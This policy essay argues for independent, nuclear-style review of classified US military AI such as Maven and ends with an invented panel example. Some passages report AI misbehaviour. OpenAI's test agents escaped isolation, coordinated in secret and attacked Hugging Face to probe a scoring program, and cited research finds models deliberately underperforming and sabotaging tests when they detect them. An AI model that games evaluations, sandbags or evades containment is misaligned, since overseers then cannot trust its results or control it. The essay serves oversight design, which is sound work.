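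In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the transition to other companies' models was complete, and that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Michael was reporting users' impressions and gave no test results. The department changed Maven's model well before the standard assessment was due, even though an evaluation of Maven with Claude would show little about how well it works with ChatGPT or Grok.

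Some possible uses are much closer to a decision to kill. A defence official said that staff might give a generative AI system a list of possible targets and ask which to strike first, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026). People would check the recommendation. The official was describing a possible use, so it is unclear whether the military has begun doing this.

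The department also plans to use AI to help classify documents. In October, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of the tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's authoritative reference for new classification decisions. It could then influence how much of an evaluator's report the public may read.

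### The Pentagon's AI office

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, both promotes military AI and oversees its responsible use. The office's Responsible AI Division is meant to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026).

The office reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department put it under Michael, who later helped recruit the eight companies for the classified networks. Its head, Cameron Stanley, has run Project Maven and worked for Amazon Web Services, one of the eight, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. No public evidence shows that these ties have biased an evaluation, but they would make an unfavourable result awkward. A similar conflict led Congress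 to create the nuclear safety board.

The Responsible AI Division is also very small. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten posts, and officials doubted they would fill the rest during the reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) also reports that the council meant to help parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

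GAO surveyed officials working on ten Defense Department AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Four said the project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines, which come from a memo and do not have the force of a formal instruction. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) notes that these were only ten of the 378 AI uses the department had reported, and that some were at an early stage. The uncertainty about monitoring is still worrying, because a model may face conditions in the field that nobody tested.

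Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made speed the priority, writing in his January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*). Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth could be right about some uses, since a slow military may also lose lives. But the Drell panel put the burden of proof on the other side, asking a weapon's sponsors to show that it was safe.

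The public can learn less about the AI office than before. Its website now lists only Stanley and his principal deputy, and in November Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven, Vincent reported.

### The military's testers

Each service also has operational testers, who try out equipment under realistic conditions. They are separate from the offices that buy the equipment but answer to the leaders of the same service. The Drell panel saw a similar weakness in the nuclear safety groups that the services chaired.

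The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this work for the whole department. Congress created the office in 1983, gave it access to test records, and let it report directly to both the Defense Secretary and Congress. It is the part of the Pentagon most like an independent nuclear reviewer. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, arguing that some of its work was redundant and slowed new weapons. The Pentagon also took many of the office's past annual reports offline in July 2026.

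The office's procedures do not fit AI models very well, because it reports on major weapons before full production begins, whereas a company may release a new model several times a year. Maven may receive closer attention because the department is turning it into a formal acquisition programme. GAO has separately asked the Pentagon to modernise its test policies for all weapons. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO made 13 recommendations.

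*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study done for the Air Force, found that the service lacked a standard, repeatable process for testing AI. It advised the Air Force to put a senior leader in charge of testing and to keep testing systems throughout their working lives.

In February 2025 the Pentagon issued a guidebook on testing AI systems. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) cites it as one of the department's existing policies on reliable AI. GAO's survey suggests that the continued testing the Academies recommended is still not routine across the department.

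### What Congress ordered

In section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the department to set up a team drawn from several of its offices to assess AI models. The team must write a standard framework that covers performance, testing, security and ethical principles. It must also decide how closely to examine each model according to the risk of its intended use. The framework is due by 1 June 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028, 20 months after it approved the eight companies.

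The head of the Pentagon's AI office leads the team, so it is not independent of the programmes it will assess. Congress also set no pass marks, so the department can choose both the tests and the passing scores, whereas nuclear reviewers could compare a warhead with published numerical limits. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive and other unintended behaviour, recommended that the department set acceptable failure rates in its test plans before testing begins. Apollo has an interest in more testing of this kind, but the advice is sensible, because officials could otherwise lower the standard after seeing a poor result.

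The duty to assess major systems covers only those with at least 500 users a year in the department, and excludes systems used solely for research or testing. If 40 planners used one model to rank targets and 5,000 clerks used another to summarise memos, the department would have to assess the memo tool but not necessarily the targeting tool. Basumallik and colleagues pointed out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users, and urged Congress to ask how the department will assess them. The team's best safeguard is a duty to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each major milestone.

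Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare policy for systems more advanced than today's, including any that approach general human ability. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The other named members are senior officers and officials, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. The committee must consider how commanders would oversee and override such systems. It does not test systems and has no staff or budget of its own.

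The department had to create the committee by 1 April 2026, but by 30 June there was no public sign that it had. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It only has to meet once every three months, so it may have met just three or four times by then. The Drell panel made a related complaint about the busy officials who reviewed nuclear safety.

Section 1061 is closer to nuclear practice. If the department waives its policy on autonomous weapons, it must notify the defence committees within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and describe the weapon and the reason for the waiver, but the department can add a classified annex. Section 1061 covers only waivers, though Congress could have required the same format for test results on classified AI.

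The fiscal 2027 act has added nothing so far. The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain because the two chambers still had to agree on a final text before control of Congress changed. The drafts include provisions on reporting AI incidents within the department. Both chambers also want new rules for autonomous weapons, and the Senate's are much more detailed.

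### CAISI and its 40 evaluations

CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, is more independent of the military. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Its director called the evaluations independent. Its parent body, NIST, wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often remove some or all of a model's safeguards for these tests so that evaluators can see what it can do.

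The announcement does not show that CAISI has evaluated classified military AI. NIST wrote only that the agreements "support testing in classified environments", while Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would test the models in such environments. Neither account identifies any of the 40 evaluations as classified.

A classified test might not examine a military use. CAISI's evaluators could, for example, ask a commercial model classified questions about weapons to find out whether it would help an attacker. This would show whether the commercial product is dangerous, but not whether Maven gives commanders reliable advice when it uses that model.

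CAISI can bring in experts from across the government, some of whom may know these uses well. But companies make any improvements voluntarily, and the announcement mentions no power to delay a military deployment.

### How the government's evaluators compare

| Evaluator | Independent of the buyer? | What it can see | Must anyone answer it? | Does it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's AI office and its assessment team | No | In principle, the department's AI systems and test results | No outside body; the team must brief Congress | Little about classified systems |
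| AI Futures Steering Committee | No | What its members' organisations provide | It reports to Congress, which need not reply | The law requires no public report |
| Services' testers | Partly | The systems they test | Their service decides what to do | Rarely in detail |
| Operational test office | Largely, though inside the Pentagon | The test records it considers necessary | Its reports go to the secretary and Congress, but it cannot order repairs | Yes, but many past reports are now offline |
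| CAISI | Yes, though part of the executive branch | Companies' models, often without safeguards | No | Some results, but no full list of the 40 |
| GAO | Yes, it serves Congress | Documents and officials; it does not test models | The department must reply to its recommendations | Yes |

The operational test office has the best combination of independence and access, so its staff cuts are especially damaging. GAO has the clearest right to a reply, and the Pentagon agreed with its latest recommendations. However, GAO audits how the department manages AI and does not try to make a model fail.

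On 27 October Michael told the Pentagon's Science, Technology and Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, to study how to bring more commercial AI onto classified networks. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*, the study will cover security approvals, purchasing rules and the management of AI models. The board may recommend better controls, but its task is to remove barriers to adoption, not to judge whether particular models are safe.

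### METR and the attack on Hugging Face

A civilian case shows that outsiders can examine a company's private AI records and publish useful findings quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, published its investigation on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

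METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers. OpenAI and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own reports the same day, so readers could compare three accounts.

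METR was independent of OpenAI, but its access depended on OpenAI's cooperation, much as JASON's depends on the agency that orders a study. OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. If agents misbehaved similarly on a classified network, the victim might be another part of the military, and the messages between the agents would probably be classified. METR's staff would then need clearances to read them and government approval to publish what they found.

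### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that nobody can enforce in court. The Associated Press reported that each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to deal with the risks of advanced AI.

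The auditors would probably not examine classified uses. A company can show an auditor its own training records and safety tests, but it cannot give anyone access to a classified military network. The auditor would need a security clearance, and the Defense Department would have to agree that the auditor has a need to know. There is no public sign that the department has agreed.

The signatories also match poorly with the companies approved to put AI on the classified networks. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection have approval but did not sign. Anthropic signed, but the military is abandoning its models.

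Trump later set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Michael is a member. The two could probably arrange clearances for some auditors, but Michael would then help choose who inspects systems that his own office brought into the military.

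## Which parts of nuclear weapons review would work for military AI?

Most of the procedures of nuclear weapons review would work for military AI if the deadlines were much shorter. Using rival expert teams, reporting directly to the Secretary, passing on dissent unaltered and requiring a response to findings all depend little on the technology under review. Numerical safety limits would transfer badly because nobody can predict an AI model's failures from theory, and yearly assessments would be too slow because companies replace their models within months. Several people have proposed independent checks on secret government AI, but nobody appears to have publicly proposed a panel like the one Sidney Drell led in 1990. The comparison below therefore draws directly on the nuclear record rather than on an existing plan.

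### Who has proposed outside review

The closest proposal covers AI models' hacking abilities rather than their use in targeting. Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409, several agencies must develop secret tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the tests and alone decides which models exceed the threshold. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) argues that nobody outside could catch a mistake. It recommends giving the testing to federally funded research centres. Universities or non-profit organisations usually run these centres, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff.

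Under this plan, a company would volunteer its model, and a research centre would test it on isolated computers. For each threshold, the centre would report in secret that the model exceeds it, that the model does not exceed it, or that the answer is undetermined. NSA would still make the final decision. The memo suggests a budget of $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The memo acknowledges that the extra step would take time.

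The centres would have little reason to please AI companies, which do not fund them. But the Defense Department sponsors them, so they would be less independent when judging the department's own use of a model. MITRE, which runs one of the four centres in the plan, also employs JASON's support staff. The Pentagon's cancellation of JASON's contract in 2019 showed how abruptly a sponsor can drop its advisers.

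Other proposals start from civil liberties. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* recommends copying the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines secret counterterrorism programmes. Bogen told that board in *Opening Statement* that independent agencies were needed so that security agencies would not "grade their own homework". Such a board is well suited to judging whether a system violates people's rights, but it would need different experts to judge whether a target recommendation is sound.

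In September 2025 U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would put a programme for evaluating advanced AI in the Energy Department, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reports that the programme would collect data on the likelihood of AI incidents, a much broader task than reviewing one military system.

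Most writers who draw on nuclear history focus on something other than warhead review. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies mainly on arms control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes that NNSA, Strategic Command and other agencies write common rules for AI in nuclear command and stockpile work, which would leave insiders in charge. JASON itself surveyed AI research and its possible military uses for the Pentagon in January 2017, but it did not test a system in service (Federation of American Scientists, 2017).

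### A written standard

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that military AI should meet risk limits set through democratic debate, as nuclear systems did, and that AI companies have instead been choosing their own. The paper cites the levels engineers use for safety equipment. The strictest level allows between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. The 1968 limit for nuclear accidents, one in a million, is at least ten times stricter.

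The nuclear limit applies to an event that everyone can recognise, a nuclear detonation. A "bad target recommendation" is much vaguer, because whether a recommendation is bad may depend on the intelligence available, the law and the commander's aims. A usable standard would have to name particular failures, such as putting a hospital on a strike list, citing an intelligence report that does not exist, or ignoring a commander's restriction, and could set a separate limit for each.

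The limits should also cover the whole system, since Khlaaf and Myers West warn that errors accumulate when one AI tool feeds another. Suppose one tool translates intercepted calls with 98 per cent accuracy, another identifies the speaker with 95 per cent accuracy, and a third finds the location with 97 per cent accuracy. If the errors are independent, all three are right about 90 per cent of the time (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97), so roughly one recommendation in ten rests on a mistake even though each tool is wrong at most one time in 20.

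Nuclear standards that contain no numbers may suit AI better than numerical ones. A 1990 Energy Department order, which the House Armed Services Committee panel reproduced, required "positive measures" against accidents and unauthorised use, meaning design features, rules or procedures that provide safety. The order defined "prevent" as minimising a possibility, not ruling it out. A similar rule for AI could require a safeguard that stops a model's output from reaching a weapon until a person approves it. Inspectors could check that the safeguard exists and works even if they could not calculate how often the model fails.

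### The burden of proof

The Drell panel's rule that sponsors must prove a weapon safe would need almost no change, because it governs decisions and does not depend on physics. A June 2026 bill comes fairly close to this rule. It would require realistic operational tests and written approval from an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for certain uses, including lethal targeting (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, 2026). According to PolicyRisk's summary, Congress would get at least 15 days' notice before first use, with a narrow 48-hour exception for national security.

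The weak point is that the person who signs might be judging the proof of safety for a technology they sponsored. Emil Michael, for example, is an under secretary who helped to bring eight companies onto the classified networks. Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* reports that some arms control experts and advocates welcomed this bill and another Senate bill but feared that workarounds could make them ineffective.

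Requiring proof may also keep a useful tool out of service while its sponsors collect evidence. The sponsors might reasonably ask for the tool to be compared with the officers who do the job now. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety limit because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The comparison still seems worth making, but a model that matches the officers' average performance can still be more dangerous, because all its copies may make the same mistake, while tired officers will probably make different ones.

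### Rival teams

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes between checking a company's own assessment and testing a model by independent methods. The weapons laboratories' red teams and dual validation teams differ in much the same way. Military AI needs independent testing more than checks of the company's own assessment, because the company and its military customer may both want a favourable result.

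An AI red team would also need to examine the whole system, as the Drell panel wanted for weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that such teams typically probe a general model for harmful outputs without considering where it will be used. For Maven, a whole-system review would mean testing the model together with its maps, intelligence feeds and users, some of them working under time pressure.

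Competing AI companies would be the most knowledgeable rival reviewers, but each would gain from failing another's model and might learn its secrets. The contest over the Reliable Replacement Warhead left lasting resentment even between two government laboratories. Two evaluation groups with no product to sell, such as CAISI and a federally funded research centre, would be safer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, since there are only about five leading companies. The two evaluation groups should write separate tests and avoid using the same AI model to grade the answers, or they may overlook the same faults.

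Reviews of military AI would be hard to staff because AI specialists are scarce. Nuclear specialists were scarce too, and the House Armed Services Committee panel wanted the law changed so that they could hold government posts with real authority and then return to their old jobs. Similar exchanges would help with AI, but nobody should evaluate a model made by a company they expect to rejoin.

### Reaching the Secretary and getting an answer

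The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that nobody below the Air Force Secretary and the service chiefs had enough authority to change AI testing across the department. It therefore recommended that its proposed head of AI testing report to the Secretary. An outside panel would also need to be able to report directly to the Secretary, without permission from the office that bought the system.

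Congress could copy the rule on laboratory directors' letters almost word for word. Under the copied rule, the Defense Secretary could comment on a panel's report but would have to forward it to Congress unaltered, together with any dissent. The research-centre plan for cyber tests is weaker on this point because none of its listed steps sends the secret report to Congress. But its "undetermined" verdict is worth copying because it lets evaluators report missing evidence without having to call a model safe or dangerous.

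An evaluator can also be bypassed if it is slow. The Institute for Security and Technology points out this risk in its critique of a proposed framework for civilian AI. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a model, and a company could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI* proposes a company review body that would also lack a veto. The body would issue findings on government contracts and rely on transparency if the chief executive declined to act.

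A military AI panel could have the DNFSB's power to require a written answer, but the Defense Secretary should have to answer before the model enters service. The DNFSB has sometimes waited years for the Energy Department to act, and an AI model would be long out of use by then. Under this rule, failing to answer would delay the deployment rather than the review.

### A public report with a secret annex

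Executive Order 14409 has drawn criticism for its secrecy. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that the order places the most consequential judgements almost entirely inside an intelligence agency. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests secret but publishing a general threshold, so that companies know when a review applies.

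This resembles the nuclear practice of publishing conclusions without weapon data, but it is harder to decide what can safely be published about AI. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* argues that the opacity of AI adds to the usual problems of secrecy because overseers also struggle to tell whether a particular tool is being used lawfully. Some AI faults are also easier to exploit. An enemy who learns that a model misreads a certain phrase can put that phrase into radio traffic the same day, while one who reads that the W88 warhead sits beside a rocket motor still has to reach the missile.

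The public part could therefore describe the kind of fault, how often it occurred and how serious it was, while the annex contained the exact input. If even the general description would help an enemy, the panel could delay publishing it until the department had fixed the fault. The department should have to set a publication date, because otherwise the delay could easily become permanent.

### Models that change within months

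The annual warhead assessment takes about 14 months. An assessment of a military AI model that took as long might describe a model the military no longer used. The National Academies' Air Force study warned that an AI system's performance could change significantly with every update, and that treating its requirements like hardware requirements would probably cause unnecessary delays.

But many AI tests are easy to repeat. Evaluators can run a model through thousands of stored scenarios overnight, while a flight test of a mock warhead needs a missile or an aircraft. A panel could approve a particular version of a model, with its instructions and data connections, for a particular use. After a small update, evaluators would rerun the stored tests and look for changes in the results. A change of supplier, such as Maven's move away from Claude, would require a new review.

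Lawfare, which covers national security law, points out that laws requiring officials to notify Congress assume separate, identifiable actions, while an AI system for battlefield command may run all day. Lawfare also asks whether legislators and their staff have the expertise to judge what they receive. Congress could solve part of the first problem by requiring notice whenever the model or its use changes significantly, and a cleared panel could provide the expertise.

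### Physics and the lack of a theory

Warhead designers have equations that describe an implosion and records of more than a thousand nuclear tests. If plutonium becomes slightly stronger with age, they can estimate the effect before anyone observes a failure. AI evaluators have no comparable theory. The National Academies explained that the calculations inside most trained models are predictable, but that scientists poorly understand how the models behave when data are noisy, incomplete or corrupted. Models often fail abruptly under these conditions, and the failures are hard to anticipate.

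Outsiders also have no simple physical way to measure what a military AI model will do. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts AI with arms control, where inspectors used neutron readings to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one with the same first stage.

Evaluators can still measure a rough margin by experiment. They might add false reports to a model's intelligence feed until its target rankings became unacceptable. If that happened when 15 per cent of the reports were false, and commanders expected about 5 per cent in a real war, the model would appear to have a margin of ten percentage points. But the figure would apply only to the kinds of false report tested. A cleverer deception might cause a failure at 1 per cent, and evaluators would have no theory for predicting it.

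### What three million trials would show

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below p, that chance must be 5 per cent or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
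| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

A single failure raises the last figure to about 4.7 million trials. Nobody can stage millions of plane crashes with nuclear warheads aboard, but an AI evaluator could at least get enough computing time for millions of trials. If each trial took 30 seconds and 1,000 copies of the model ran at once, three million trials would take about 25 hours.

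But the trials would probably not be independent. An evaluator might write 3,000 scenarios and produce 1,000 variations of each by changing names, dates and places. If all the variations of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test contains only about 3,000 independent trials. Three million results without a failure would then support a failure rate below one in 1,000 rather than below one in a million.

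The trials would also have to resemble real use, where an enemy will look for inputs that the evaluators left out. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) notes that section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires a security framework covering poisoned data and deliberate tampering. Such a framework may reduce these attacks, but ordinary trials cannot measure how often an intelligent opponent will succeed, however many are run.

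Nuclear reviewers combine tests of individual parts with physical barriers, fault trees and what the Drell panel called "a certain amount of good judgment". AI evaluators can similarly test a model and its safeguards separately. Suppose a model recommends a protected site as a target once in 1,000 cases, and a separate program that checks targets against a list of protected sites misses one in 1,000. About 3,000 trials of each without a failure would support those rates. If their failures are independent, both will fail in only one case in a million.

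The combined failure rate depends on the model and the checking program failing independently, like the two strong links in a warhead. If both use the same outdated list, they will miss the same hospital, and the combined rate may be close to one in 1,000. Human approval adds protection only if the officer has the time and information to disagree. An officer who has learned to trust the model might stop only half of its bad recommendations, for example, rather than 90 per cent.

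### Companies own the models

The government controls its warhead designs and pays for the laboratories that hold the records. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) says the state plays a small role in AI development, unlike in technologies such as nuclear weapons. Reviewers of military AI need the department's permission to see how it uses a model, and the cooperation of the company that developed the model to see how it works. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that corporate secrecy and military classification together prevent independent scrutiny.

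Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* suggests that contractors might also hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if the Defense Department had to report the models' vulnerabilities widely. A secret annex would ease this concern but not remove it, because a company could still lose its contract over a damaging verdict.

The simplest remedy is to put the right of access in the contract, which could require the company to provide the exact model, its test records and engineers who can answer questions. During the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the Federation of American Scientists argued that a company's limits on military use matter only if technical and contractual safeguards enforce them. The same is true of inspection rights. The department has the most leverage before it signs, because changing supplier later is slow and expensive.

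### Models that detect a test

Unlike a nuclear weapon's pit, an AI model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) says that models have deliberately underperformed and sabotaged tests during evaluations. It recommends looking for such behaviour first in controlled settings and then in realistic operations, starting with low-stakes, unclassified work. It also calls for evaluators to have deeper access to a model's internal workings, since the model's answers alone may not reveal that it has recognised a test.

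Khlaaf and Myers West are sceptical of this approach because they think the attention to models' supposed autonomy is speculative and distracts from ordinary questions, such as whether a system works in its intended setting. The concern about autonomy looks much less speculative now than when they wrote in 2025, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. But they are still right that a general test for deceptive behaviour cannot show that a targeting tool is accurate, so a military panel would need both kinds of test.

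Evaluators could make tests harder for the model to recognise by using stored data from real operations, or by running the model alongside officers without showing them its advice. The second method might need full approval first if used during a live mission, because Gillibrand's bill excludes evaluation from its definition of operational deployment only when the evaluation takes place in a controlled environment (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026).

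None of these methods can prove that a model would behave the same way in war. Apollo therefore recommends control evaluations, which test whether the safeguards would contain the harm if the model misbehaved. Warhead designers reasoned similarly when they added a weak link, which should break before an accident can defeat the strong links.

### A panel for one targeting model

Suppose the Defense Department wants to use a commercial AI model in Maven to rank possible targets, with an officer approving every strike. The example and its results are invented. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) has rules for AI that prioritises or recommends targets, but only when the AI is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. Officials might argue that Maven is not a weapon system, so the panel's authority would have to come from a separate law.

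The House and Senate armed services committees write the panel's charge. They ask the panel whether the version of the model under review meets limits published before the tests, whether the safeguards work when the model fails, and what evidence is missing. One limit is that the model ranks a protected site as a target in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary cases. The panel has 60 days to answer. It does not judge whether any military operation is wise.

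The committees choose seven members from a standing pool of people who already have clearances, because a background investigation could take longer than the model stays in use. They pick two AI evaluators, a statistician, a safety engineer, a retired targeting officer, a lawyer who knows the law of war, and a specialist in how people use automated advice. None of them works for the programme, the supplier or a competitor, and none may join those companies for two years afterwards.

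The contract and the law give the panel access to the exact model that Maven uses, a separate copy without safeguards, the model's internal workings, past logs, and stored intelligence. They also let the panel interview users and company engineers. Anyone who refuses a request from the panel must explain why to both committees within three days.

Two teams write their tests separately. The model ranks no protected site as a target in 3,000 ordinary scenarios, which just meets the published limit if the scenarios are independent. In 400 further tests with planted false reports, it ranks a hospital as a target 12 times, or 3 per cent. The checking program blocks 11 of these. The twelfth gets through because the hospital is missing from an outdated list that both the model and the checking program use.

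| Subject | Public part | Secret annex |
|---|---|---|
| System | The company, the model version and its general purpose | The command, networks and intelligence sources |
| Tests | The number and kinds of scenario, and who wrote them | The scenarios and the stored intelligence |
| Results | No failures in 3,000 ordinary tests; 12 in 400 deception tests, one of which got past the checking program | The false reports that worked, and the sites involved |
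| Verdict | Not shown to be safe where the list of protected sites is out of date | The regions where the list is out of date |
| Dissent | One member would bar all use until the model resists planted reports | The evidence behind the dissent |
| Missing evidence | No tests with damaged communications | Which networks the panel could not test |

The Defense Secretary and both committees receive the two parts at the same time, with the dissent unaltered. Security officials may remove secret facts from the public part, but they must state how many passages they removed and why. The panel can add a sentence saying whether the remaining text is a fair summary.

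The Secretary has 14 days to accept or reject each recommendation in writing, and the model cannot enter service until he answers. He accepts the verdict, limits the model to regions with a current list, and rejects the dissenting member's proposed ban, giving his reasons. Two months later, the company updates the model. Evaluators rerun all 3,400 tests overnight, and the approval lapses unless two panel members confirm that the results are no worse.
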